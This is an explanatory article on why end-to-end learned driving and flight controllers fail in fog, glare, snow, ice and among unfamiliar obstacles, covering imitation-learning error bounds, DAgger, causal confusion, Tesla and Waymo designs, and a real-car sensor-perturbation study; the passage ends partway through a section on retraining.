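# How end-to-end learned driving and flight controllers fail in bad weather, sudden change and among unknown obstacles

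## What is an end-to-end learned controller?

An end-to-end learned controller is a neural network trained as a whole to turn sensor readings into a planned path, or directly into steering, braking or thrust commands. Carmakers and robotaxi companies use such networks to drive cars, and researchers use them to fly drones. The usual alternative is a modular system, in which engineers build separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control.

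End-to-end and modular systems are less distinct than their names suggest. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) count a system as end-to-end when its developers optimise the whole mapping from inputs to outputs for the final driving action or path. Many end-to-end networks still compute maps or lists of objects along the way, but under this definition the driving objective must shape those intermediate results too.

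### One camera frame through two designs

In a modular driving system, a perception module finds the vehicles, pedestrians and lane markings in an image from a camera behind the windscreen, combines them with readings from other sensors and works out where the car is. It outputs a list that might include a truck 40 metres ahead, the truck's speed and the position of the lane edge. A prediction module estimates how each object will move over the next few seconds. A planner then picks a path and speed that keep clear of those objects, and a motion controller converts the path into steering and braking, correcting small errors as the car moves. Grigorescu, Cocias and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, divide the pipeline slightly differently and note that each part can be a neural network or hand-written software. A modular system may therefore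 use machine learning throughout, but it has no single training objective covering all the parts.

The handovers between modules help engineers, who can open the list after a mistake and see that the truck was missing, but they also lose information. If fog blurs the truck and the perception module leaves it off the list, the planner gets no sign that anything was doubtful. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives this loss of information, and the errors that accumulate from one module to the next, as the main reasons to train the parts together.

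DAVE-2, a lane-following network that NVIDIA built in 2016, turns a camera frame into a steering command. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes its nine layers. One fixed layer normalises the image, five convolutional layers extract visual features, and three fully connected layers reduce those features to a single number, 1/*r*, where *r* is the turning radius in metres. This number is zero for straight ahead, negative for a left turn and positive for a right turn. The network has about 250,000 parameters, and the system ran at 30 frames per second. No layer outputs a label such as "lane marking" or "car", and Bojarski and colleagues noted that they could not say where feature extraction stops and steering begins.

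Most later driving networks output a path as a series of waypoints, which a conventional controller then follows. The practical reason, according to Guan and colleagues, is that other software can check a path for collisions or for leaving the road before the car follows it, but can do much less with a bare steering command. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's description of a recent driving model, gives 100 milliseconds as the typical time limit for these planners, or ten new plans a second.

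### How the networks learn

DAVE-2 learned by imitation learning, which means copying recorded expert actions. The developers drove for about 72 hours, stored each camera image *x* with the human's steering command 1/*r*, and adjusted the network's weights θ to shrink the average squared gap between its output *f* and the human's command:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f_\theta(x_i)-\frac{1}{r_i}\right)^2$$

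Good human driving is incomplete training data because good drivers rarely drift towards the verge, so they rarely show how to get back. Bojarski and colleagues dealt with this by adding one camera to the left and another to the right. They trained the network on those images as though the car were off-centre, replacing the human's command with one that would bring the car back within two seconds.

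Reinforcement learning replaces the expert with a reward. At each step the controller receives an observation and takes an action, the situation changes, and a scoring rule assigns a reward, which might be positive for progress and strongly negative for a collision. Training searches for the policy (the rule that maps observations to actions) that collects the most reward over time. Because the controller crashes many times during training, developers usually train it in simulation. Guan and colleagues consider reinforcement learning less dominant than imitation in driving, and most useful for teaching a network to recover from its own mistakes.

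Both methods fit the network to the situations that came up in training. Researchers call a difference between those situations and the ones the controller meets in use distribution shift. Weather can cause it, and so can the controller's own errors. A small steering error can put the car in a position that no recorded driver was in, which makes the next output a little worse, and the errors can compound until the car leaves its route or hits something.

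A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its maker designed it to operate. The training data may not cover that domain well. NVIDIA's 72 hours of training data included fog, snow, rain and low sun, so all four could generously be counted as part of DAVE-2's domain, but each can have made up only part of that small collection.

### From ALVINN to vision-language-action models

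End-to-end learned control is older than modern deep learning. Pomerleau's *ALVINN*, usually dated to 1989, describes a network at Carnegie Mellon University that took a 30-by-32-pixel video image and a coarse laser range image, passed them through 29 hidden units, and chose among 45 steering directions. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 simulated road images. It drove a converted van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus in sunny autumn weather. Pomerleau warned that such a network needs training examples of recovery as well as of accurate driving, and that too little variety in training would make it perform poorly.

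ALVINN had another weakness that took decades to fix. At a fork, the network could output two quite different directions and oscillate between them, because nothing in the image showed which way the driver wanted to go. Later developers added the navigation command (left, right, straight on) as an input, a method that Guan and colleagues' survey lists as conditional imitation learning.

Bojarski and colleagues note that ALVINN had already shown that such a network could steer a car on public roads. DAVE-2 applied far more data and computing power to the same task. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. An earlier project, DAVE, used a small radio-controlled car off-road and averaged about 20 metres between crashes in complex surroundings.

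UniAD (Hu et al., 2023) puts the modular stages back inside a single network. It combines images from several cameras into one bird's-eye-view representation of the surroundings. Linked parts of the network then track road users, map the lanes, forecast everyone's motion and predict which ground other road users will occupy, and a planner produces waypoints for the car. These parts pass each other learned vectors, which can carry more information than a list of bounding boxes. Although UniAD is a flagship end-to-end design, its last step is not learned. At run time, a hand-written optimisation routine shifts the planned path away from ground that is predicted to be occupied.

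The newest designs are vision-language-action models, which build on a language model, take in images, may write out their reasoning, and output a driving or flight action. NVIDIA's Alpamayo is a well-documented example. *Training Cars to Reason*, a newsletter's summary of the first version, says it takes in two seconds of video from each of four cameras, text commands and the car's recent motion. Its first component then writes a short text linking a driving decision to its causes. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that a second component starts from random noise and refines it in steps into acceleration and curvature values, guided by the first component's internal state. These values give a path for the next 6.4 seconds. By August 2026 NVIDIA (2026) was offering a family of these models for robotaxis.

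Generating text adds to the time a model takes to plan. NVIDIA measured 99 milliseconds per plan for Alpamayo-R1 on one of its workstation processors, just inside the usual limit. *FlashDrive* (2026), a project to speed up such models, measured about 704 milliseconds for Alpamayo 1 before its changes and 155 after them. A car at a motorway speed of 30 metres per second covers about 3 metres in 99 milliseconds and 21 metres in 704. That difference matters a good deal when conditions change suddenly, and it depends on the computer and surrounding software as well as the model.

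### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Researchers test these controllers in two ways, which can give opposite results. An open-loop test runs the model on recorded data and measures how far its planned path lies from the one the human drove. The model's outputs don't affect the recording. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions move the vehicle, in a simulator or on a road, which changes what the cameras record next. Only a closed-loop test can show whether a controller recovers from its own errors.

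DAVE-2's developers built an early closed-loop simulator from recorded video. After each steering command, they warped the next frame to show the view from the car's new position. Each time the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, they counted a six-second human intervention. The score was the percentage of time without intervention, so ten interventions in ten minutes gave 90%.

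Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) showed how badly open-loop tests can mislead in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* Using nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, they trained a small network with no camera input. It received only the car's speed, acceleration and heading, plus a navigation command. Its planned paths lay on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's, against 0.46 for a version of UniAD that had both cameras and the car's own motion data. Nearly three-quarters of the nuScenes data is straight driving, where carrying on as before is a good answer. When they fed blank images to VAD, another end-to-end planner, its perception collapsed but its planned paths hardly changed. The network without cameras did worse than UniAD on a measure they added, hitting the kerb in 2.9% of plans against 1.6%.

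This result means open-loop tests can be misleading about fog and snow, because a planner that barely uses its cameras will look robust to bad visibility. Closed-loop simulators also have a weakness. Their images and traffic differ from real ones, so a good score does not establish how a car will behave on a wet road at night.

### Controllers for drones

Learned flight controllers come in two families that share little beyond their training methods. A state-based policy takes in the aircraft's position, velocity, tilt and rate of rotation, which inertial sensors and a positioning system supply. It outputs a thrust for each motor, or a total thrust and a set of rotation rates for a simple inner controller, often a hundred or more times a second. Developers commonly train it by reinforcement learning in simulation. Its job resembles that of the motion controller in a modular car. It receives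 no images, so it cannot respond to a tree in its path, but it is exposed to gusts, heavier loads and damaged propellers because they make the aircraft fly differently from what it learned.

A vision-based policy steers by camera images or by depth images, in which each pixel holds a distance. It usually also receives the drone's speed and tilt and the direction of the goal. Most such policies output a velocity, an acceleration or a short path at roughly the camera's frame rate, and a conventional flight controller runs the motors. Some research systems output thrust and rotation rates directly from pixels. Unfamiliar scenery and obstacles are the obvious danger for vision-based policies. Researchers call both families "end-to-end", so readers need to know a network's inputs to interpret a claim that a learned drone controller "handles disturbances".

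### What Tesla and Waymo run

In driver assistance (Level 2 on the 0-to-5 SAE scale), the system steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches the road and must be ready to take over at any moment. In driverless operation (Level 4), nobody in the vehicle has to watch the road or take over, so the system must handle every failure inside its operational design domain itself, even if only by stopping safely.

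Tesla sells the first kind to car owners as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and also runs a robotaxi service. Ashok Elluswamy, its vice-president of AI, gave the company's fullest public account of the design in an October 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025). He described a single large network that takes in raw video, the route and the car's own motion, and outputs the next steering and acceleration values. Thirty seconds of video from seven or eight cameras comes to roughly two billion tokens, the units of data such a network processes, and the network must reduce them to about two. Elluswamy acknowledged that such a large reduction may lead the network to learn accidental correlations, and said that Tesla counters this by selecting rare situations from its customers' driving.

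Modules were easier to debug, but Elluswamy justified replacing them with the example of a car that crosses into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. A programmer would struggle to specify how bad a puddle is compared with driving on the wrong side of the road, but a network can learn the trade-off from human drivers. Developers can still prompt the network to output objects, road boundaries or an explanation in words, and use these outputs for training and debugging. Elluswamy described no separate component that checks the chosen action before the car carries it out.

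Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to a first group of owners on 21 November 2026, with wide release planned for December. In the release notes, reprinted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla announces a new image-processing stage pretrained on millions of internet videos, better avoidance of deep standing water and better speed control in bad weather. Tesla credits the new stage with a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions but gives no baseline or counting method. The first release learns navigation from customers' route choices only at the start and end of a trip, which bears on the "end-to-end" label. Tesla promises to extend this to the rest of the route later.

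Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026. The company has moved towards the same kind of training without adopting the same kind of system. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that Waymo trains end to end, so it fits Guan and colleagues' definition. One part fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data for fast reactions. A slower vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane. A decoder then predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's path. Waymo compresses this large model into smaller ones that can run on the vehicle.

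Unlike Tesla's network as Elluswamy described it, Waymo's model also outputs explicit objects and road layouts, the car carries detailed maps, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says driverless service must have that layer because a pure pixels-to-steering network can fail in ways nobody can trace. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the best models still hallucinate and that a car has no refresh button.

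Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, and its post cites the company's own mileage as evidence but doesn't compare the two designs under the same conditions. The checking layer is also less independent than it sounds. It is an AI system too, and according to the 2025 account, the main model's decoder produces signals for the validation step. If spray or fog hides an object from the main model, the check may rely on the same faulty information.

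Waymo and Tesla both changed their designs while their cars were on the road. Waymo began with many specialised modules and merged them over time. Elluswamy said only that Tesla switched to a single network in "the last few years", so some of Tesla's low-visibility crashes may involve older, more modular software. Waymo's recalls concern a learned driver with other components around it.

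## Why does an unfamiliar situation make these controllers fail?

A learned controller's own mistakes can put it in an unfamiliar situation. A small steering error gives the camera a view that is rarer in the training data, which makes the next command a little worse and the next view rarer still. Researchers call this compounding error. It can happen on an empty road on a clear day, but bad weather increases the risk by making the first mistake more likely.

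### How fast errors can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out a limit on the damage:

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The learner is the trained controller, and the expert is the driver it copies. Each step of a drive gets a penalty from 0 (no problem) to 1 (the worst outcome), and *J* is the expected total penalty over *T* steps. The error rate ε is the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert gets into, so it does not measure how the learner performs once it has gone off course.

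A controller that makes ten decisions a second for 100 seconds makes *T* = 1,000 decisions. With ε = 0.0001, if each mistake affected only its own step, the expected number of mistakes would be *T*ε = 0.1, or one in every ten drives. Under the bound, the expected number can be as high as *T*²ε = 100. The extra factor of *T* is there because a mistake can make all the steps after it go wrong.

A controller this accurate can lose an average of 100 steps per run if all its mistakes fall on the first step, perhaps as it takes over the wheel. Because ε is an average over 1,000 steps, a value of 0.0001 then means a 10% chance of a mistake at that step. If the car never recovers, a mistake there loses all 1,000 steps, for an average of 100. If mistakes are equally likely at every step and the car still never recovers, the average is about 48. In both cases the loss grows roughly with the square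 of *T*. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) calls the bound tight because some problems reach it.

Most driving is more forgiving, since a car 20 centimetres off-centre can usually steer back. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later proved that plain imitation can keep the growth proportional to *T* rather than to its square. The proof assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the network can represent the expert's behaviour and uses the same weights at every step. Training must also use the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a network for giving the expert's action a low probability. In experiments on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the learner fell no further behind the expert as the task got longer.

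Steering and thrust are harder to imitate because they are continuous quantities. A network can exactly match an expert's choice among a few chess moves, but it will almost never match a steering angle to the last decimal place. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that for such actions the error can grow exponentially with *T*, even in a system that settles by itself after a disturbance. The proof uses two vehicles that respond differently to commands but look the same in the recorded demonstrations. The steering corrections that steady one vehicle destabilise the other, and a learner that copies the expert closely cannot know which vehicle it is controlling.

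Simchowitz and colleagues also found two ways to avoid this problem. The learner can commit to several actions at a time, which is called action chunking, or the expert's demonstrations can cover a wide enough spread of positions around the ideal path. DAVE-2's shifted side cameras were an early way to simulate that spread. Driving planners output several seconds of path at once, but typically replan about ten times a second and use only the start of each path, so they may gain little from chunking.

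These are all worst cases on constructed problems, and none predicts how often a given car will crash. They also assume that the vehicle and its surroundings behave in use as they did in training, so they cover only the unfamiliar situations that the controller's own mistakes lead to. Fog can raise the error rate from the start, even when the car is perfectly centred in its lane. If ε rises to 0.01 in the example above, the expected number of mistakes is 10 even without compounding. The bound rises to 10,000, more than the worst possible cost of the drive, so it no longer guarantees anything.

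### Teaching a controller to recover

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects the expert's advice in the situations the controller gets into. Developers first train the controller on the expert's drives, then let it drive while the expert gives the right action for each step. They add these corrections to the original data, retrain on everything and repeat the process.

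In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a controller learned from a human expert on a track that floats in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. Extra laps by the expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were much alike and showed no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a controller trained only on the expert's play often got stuck right up against obstacles, a position it had no example of escaping.

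DAgger's bound replaces one factor of *T* with a new quantity, *u*:

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\varepsilon_N + \text{constant}$$

Here ε with the subscript *N* is the error rate of the best single controller on the situations collected over all *N* rounds, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on track within a few steps, as when a car has drifted half a metre on a dry road, *u* is a small number that does not depend on *T*, and the cost grows in proportion to *T*. With *u* = 5 and the same error rate, the example above gives 0.5 plus the constant, instead of 100. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive, as when it sends the car sliding towards a barrier, *u* is close to *T* and DAgger guarantees no more than plain imitation.

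The guarantee also holds only if one network fits all the pooled data well and the number of rounds grows with *uT*. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots and other machines, cautions that the bound does not guarantee good performance with finite data.

Recent driving models still show the gap that DAgger was meant to close, between the situations in the training data and those a model meets when it drives. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) studied SimLingo, a camera-based vision-language-action model, in a driving simulator. Near-collisions were rare in its training data but frequent when the model was driving, and collisions accounted for roughly 80% of its failed routes.

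Zhong and colleagues found that the expert that supplies corrections in DAgger-style methods was part of the problem. This expert was a hand-written program that knew exactly where every other vehicle was. In about 30% of the moments before a collision, following its advice would still have ended in a crash, often because it braked along a fixed route when the car was already too close to stop. They let the expert swerve as well as brake, had it take over near the last moment at which it could still avoid a crash, and limited it to what SimLingo's camera could see. The new training doubled SimLingo's driving score on a set of long routes, from 22 to 44, and raised its success rate on situations absent from its training from 55% to 66%.

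Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, got a larger improvement in more familiar situations. They adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model, and tested it in 433 simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. With extra training on human recordings alone, it scored zero in 91 scenes, mostly by leaving the road or its route. With DAgger-style corrections, that number fell to 35. Path failures fell from 56 to 16 while front collisions stayed at 15, as would be expected from corrections that covered only the path and never included slowing down. They chose their settings on the same 433 scenes, which may make the result look better than it is, though their entry also came third on the hidden test of a 2026 NVIDIA competition.

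*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a version of DAgger in which the learner controls every car in the simulated traffic, so its habits also shape what the other cars do. Every version of DAgger can correct the learner only in situations that come up while it is practising, so a learner trained in a simulator without fog or fallen trees gets no corrections for handling either.

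### Shortcuts in the training data

A controller can also fail even when the car is well placed and the image contains everything it needs. Imitation learning strengthens any pattern in the input that predicts the expert's action, whether or not the expert acted because of it. Researchers call this shortcut learning, or causal confusion when the network treats something that merely accompanies or follows an action as its cause.

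de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrated the problem with a camera that films both the road and the dashboard. A warning light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, so it may never learn to look for the pedestrian. Once the network is driving, the light stays off because nobody has braked, and so the car does not brake.

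De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the expert's previous action to the input of several simple control tasks and games, for example as a small number on the screen in Pong. The networks still predicted the expert's recorded actions very well. When they acted on their own, they needed far more demonstrations to do as well as networks without the extra input, or never caught up. De Haan and colleagues also cited an earlier experiment by other researchers in the driving game GTA V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one that did not, but drove little more than half as far and had about twice as many collisions.

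Codevilla, López and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind in the CARLA driving simulator and named it the inertia problem (*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, 2019). A car that waits 30 seconds at a red light, recorded ten times a second, contributes about 300 training examples of "speed zero, no throttle" and only a handful of pulling away. The network learns that a stopped car stays stopped, so the car may never move again after the light turns green.

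More training data can make a controller fail more often in an unfamiliar situation. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network on 10 hours and on 100 hours of driving, then tested both versions on empty streets in a new town with new weather. With 100 hours, successful drives fell from 91% to 55%, and drives that ran out of time, including those in which the car stopped for good, rose from 4% to 42%. In the training town and weather, timeouts rose only from 1.3% to 2.3%, so a test under familiar conditions would hardly have revealed the problem.

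A partial fix was to make the network also estimate the car's speed from the image, which pushed it to use visual cues such as free space ahead. With 10 hours of data, this raised success on the same unfamiliar streets from 66% to 90%, but some cars still failed to restart.

Codevilla's network looked at one image at a time, while today's driving models take in seconds of video. Video shows how other road users are moving, but it also shows what the car itself has just been doing, which can lead a network to copy its last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

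Developers have since found several ways to discourage controllers from copying the car's last action. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists some, including randomly hiding the car's past motion during training and adding reinforcement learning in reconstructed scenes, where copying the last action earns no reward if the car then hits something. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) proposes processing the surroundings and the car's own motion in separate branches and combining them only late. In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adjust for typical driving contexts during training, so that the plan depends less on which context usually went with which action. They report better robustness to biased and noisy data.

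Researchers were still publishing such fixes in 2026, which suggests that the problem remains. The 2024 planner that matched human paths on recorded data without any camera had a problem related to that of the car that would not restart. Openpilot may have one too. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, its planned speed tended to fall towards zero, and on one benchmark it completed about 22% of the route on average. They did not establish why, and openpilot is not built to turn at junctions, so this may not be causal confusion.

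*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) argues that vision-language models drive better in closed-loop tests, but that we cannot tell from ordinary driving scores whether they reason about causes or have learned new shortcuts from text.

More data does not necessarily help either. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained simulated robot arms on an effectively unlimited stream of demonstrations. Networks that also received the recent past fitted the demonstrations better but performed the task worse. They may have copied the previous action, or the extra inputs may have given them more ways to encounter something unfamiliar. Park and Levine do not settle which. In two tasks, they also found that a larger dataset gave slightly worse performance than a smaller one from the same source. These results come from robot arms rather than cars, but Codevilla's result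 was similar, and the robot experiment allowed the researchers to rule out a difference in the kind of data.

### Why the network always outputs an action

A trained network applies a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations to any grid of pixel values and produces an output, whether the grid shows a motorway, thick smoke or random noise. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error on the training images, but does not directly constrain its output for other images.

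A high output probability is little help in detecting an unfamiliar situation. Many networks score each option in a fixed list and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. Suppose an image of dense smoke yields scores of 6 for driving straight on, 2 for steering left and 1 for braking. The standard conversion raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives driving straight on a probability of about 98%. This calculation compares the three options without comparing the smoke to the training images. A network like DAVE-2, which outputs a single steering value, gives no probability at all. Unless developers add a separate estimate of uncertainty, a guess looks the same as a well-founded command.

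A controller's training scores are a poor guide to what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. Park and Levine gave their networks four versions of the same input that differed only in the scale of some measurements. The training and validation errors were almost identical, but the success rates differed substantially because the networks chose different actions in the situations they reached on their own. Codevilla and colleagues found a similar difference between two driving networks that were identical except for the random seed used in training. In dense traffic in a new town, one ran into other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop when nothing was in the way.

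A network has to learn to stop, like any other action. The human drivers in the recordings stop for red lights, queues and pedestrians, but rarely because the view looks strange. The recordings therefore contain hardly any examples of braking in response to a strange view.

### Three kinds of hazard

Driving and flying are both loops, which a few symbols make easier to follow:

$$o_t = h(s_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

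At step *t*, the true situation *s* includes the vehicle's position and speed, the road and everyone else on it. The sensors *h* turn that situation into readings *o*. The controller π turns the readings into an action *a*, and the vehicle's physics *f* turns the action into the next situation. Different hazards change different parts of this loop.

**Fog, glare and dirt on the lens change *h*.** The truck is still there, but the readings no longer show it clearly. In light fog a person could still make out the truck in the image, so a network that misses it may only need more foggy training data. In dense fog or direct glare the pixels may contain no trace of the truck, and training cannot recover it. The vehicle then needs another sensor, or it has to slow down or stop. Shortcuts make these conditions more dangerous, because a planner that relies on the car's own motion will tend to keep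 its speed when fog blanks out the image.

**Ice, wind and damage change *f*.** The sensor readings may be perfect, but the same command now has a different effect. A car's braking distance is roughly *v*²/(2μ*g*), where *v* is its speed, μ the grip of the tyres and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 15 metres per second this gives about 16 metres on dry tarmac (μ around 0.7) and about 115 metres on ice (μ around 0.1). A controller that learned on dry roads to brake 30 metres before a queue would reach it on ice at nearly 13 metres per second. Similarly, a chipped propeller changes the thrust a drone gets from each command. The drone's sensors show the resulting drift at the next step, but the controller corrects it by an amount that suited the undamaged aircraft. This feedback can compensate for a small change, but a large one leaves the corrections too weak or too strong.

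The conventional software that follows the network's path can also fail in unfamiliar situations. When Gao and colleagues passed openpilot's adapted plan straight to their simulator's path-following controller, the car spun in 32 of the 433 scenes. The plan required harder braking than the car could manage, and the controller steered to compensate. The test did not depend on ice, but a plan that suits dry tarmac can likewise require harder braking than a car can manage on ice.

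**A blocked road changes *s* itself.** The sensors work and the vehicle responds normally, but the recordings contain no example of the right action. The car can meet this situation without first drifting off course. Following the lane was right for nearly every training image, so the controller is likely to do the same here. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) recorded a model that detected a vehicle blocking the road and planned to continue at full speed.

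Real weather often changes several parts of the control loop at once. Snow covers the lens, reduces grip and hides the lane markings, so even a familiar street becomes unfamiliar to the controller. Remedies for one kind of hazard do not carry over to another. Training on foggy images does not help a car brake on ice, and practising with different levels of grip in a simulator does not teach it what to do at a closed road.

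## How badly do fog, glare, rain and snow degrade learned driving in tests?

Simple physics gives a rough estimate of how much of the road a car's sensors can't see in fog. Tests on altered images show how badly a network can also misread what is still visible, but very few of these tests involve a moving car.

### How far the sensors can see

Fog droplets scatter light out of the line of sight and spread a grey glow over the scene. The contrast between an object and its background therefore shrinks with distance:

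$$C(d)=C_0e^{-\beta d}$$

Here *C*₀ is the contrast at close range, *d* is the distance in metres and β measures how thick the fog is. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which a black object's contrast drops to 5%, which is about 3/β. Fog with β = 0.06 per metre has a visibility of about 50 metres.

A car must be able to stop within the distance its sensors cover:

$$vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}\le d$$

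Here *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes take hold and *a* the deceleration. With a delay of one second and braking at 6 m/s², the limit in this fog is about 19 m/s (69 km/h). If a stopped truck came into view at 50 metres, a car travelling at 30 m/s would hit it at nearly 26 m/s, because the car needs 105 metres to stop. Most objects are harder to see than a black one. A grey car whose close-range contrast is 0.3 fades to 5% at only 30 metres, which lowers the safe speed to about 14 m/s.

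Lidar measures distance by timing a laser pulse, which must cross the fog twice. If the fog dims the laser as much as it dims visible light, about 0.25% of the light survives the trip to an object 50 metres away and back. Sensitive receivers can pick up faint echoes, so lidar can detect objects beyond the camera's limit, but distant points tend to drop out and droplets near the car return false echoes. Car radar works at a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, and loses much less of its signal. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ObsDriveBench* that radar holds up better than cameras or lidar but shows an object's shape only coarsely.

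Glare and dirt can obscure parts of the image regardless of how far away the objects are. Low sun shining into the lens can push pixels to their maximum value, which wipes out the detail there. A drop of water or a smear of mud on the windscreen blurs or hides one patch and leaves the rest sharp. A wet road reflects the sky and the lights of other cars, so it looks unlike the dry road in most training images.

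### 72 disturbances on a real car

Researchers usually test bad-weather driving by altering recorded or simulated images, without driving a real car. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) instead disturbed the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove along a public street.

Their 41 camera disturbances included simulated snow, frost, glare, smoke and darkness, as well as blur, image compression and colour changes, each at five strengths. They fed the disturbed images to a network modelled on DAVE-2, which output only steering commands and which they had trained on 292,000 images from 150 drives. Another 31 disturbances altered the lidar data of a modular system, which groups laser points into boxes with a conventional clustering algorithm and plans a path around them.

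Lambertenghi and colleagues first used a 128-second recording to measure how much each disturbance changed the network's steering compared with the original images. They then replayed recordings on the car's own computers to check that the software could disturb each camera image within 33 milliseconds and each lidar scan within 200. They tested the disturbances that were fast enough on a 450-metre street with three bends, no lane markings and parked cars jutting into the lane. The car drove part of the street at a fixed 20 km/h. They started each disturbance at its greatest strength and, if the car failed, reduced it until the car finished the route.

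Five camera disturbances, including fog and falling rain, took too long to simulate for use on the moving car. Fog took about 288 milliseconds per image and rain about 40, so the car never drove with either in its camera images. Of the 36 disturbances that did run on the moving car, 15 made it fail at some strength. The table gives the results for weather and lighting, with two kinds of image damage for comparison. The steering error is the root-mean-square change in steering-wheel angle on the recording, in degrees, over all five strengths.

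| Disturbance | Steering error on the recording | Result on the road (strength 5 is the greatest) |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 93° | Erratic start at strengths 2–5 |
| Sun glare | 65° | Turned too little at 3–5 |
| Falling rain | 64° | Too slow to run |
| Frost | 60° | Turned too much at 2, collided at 3–5 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 51° | Finished at 5 |
| Darkness | 43° | Turned too little at 5 |
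| Fog | 40° | Too slow to run |
| Smoke | 36° | Erratic start at 5 |
| JPEG compression | 34° | Turned too much at 3–5 |
| Glass-like blur | 27° | Turned too much at 3–5 |
| Snow | 26° | Finished at 5 |

The camera-driven car failed in 36 runs. In 12, the steering swung so violently at the start that the drive could not begin. In another 12, the car turned too sharply and left its path. Seven runs ended in a collision, typically with a parked car, and in five the car turned too little and drifted wide in a bend.

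Few of these failures came from poor long-range visibility. At 20 km/h, a car with the braking assumed above stops in about 8 metres, and the network needed to see only the nearby road edge and parked cars. The network mostly failed by misreading unfamiliar-looking pixels. JPEG compression, for example, made the car oversteer at three strengths, although it usually leaves a road easy for a person to recognise. One kind of simulated snow stopped the car at strength 2, while the other did no serious harm even at strength 5, so whether a network is "robust to snow" can depend on how the snow is simulated.

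The modular lidar system, by contrast, always started normally, and about five in six of its failures were collisions. Simulated rain left 91% of its detections intact on average, but the car failed at all three rain strengths. To simulate fog, Lambertenghi and colleagues kept each laser point with probability *e*^(−α*d*), so distant points vanished most often, and added false echoes close to the car. This fog left 77% of detections intact, and every fog run ended in a collision. They noticed that parked cars briefly disappeared from the detections and came back, which may have kept the planner from settling on a path. These runs cannot show whether a modular system copes better than an end-to-end one, because the two also used different sensors.

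Steering error on the recording only moderately predicted failure on the road. The rank correlation between them was ρ = 0.56 for the camera network, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For the lidar system, the correlation between lost detections and failure was 0.40. None of the five camera disturbances with the largest recorded errors, counting each strength separately, was among the five that Lambertenghi and colleagues list as causing failure most often on the road.

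That missing overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each disturbance seems to have been tested in only about one drive per strength, so dozens of combinations tie at a 100% failure rate and any choice of five among them is partly arbitrary. Comparing the largest steering jumps on the recording with the jerkiest completed drives avoids that problem, but they still matched in only one case out of five. Tests on recordings can also miss a danger. A high-pass filter, which keeps little but edges, changed the steering by only about 18 degrees, but at full strength it led to a collision 96% of the way along the route.

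### Retraining on disturbed images

Lambertenghi and colleagues then made one disturbed copy of each training image, choosing the type and strength of disturbance at random, and retrained the network on the originals and copies together. They tested the original and retrained networks on the whole street in real conditions, three times each.

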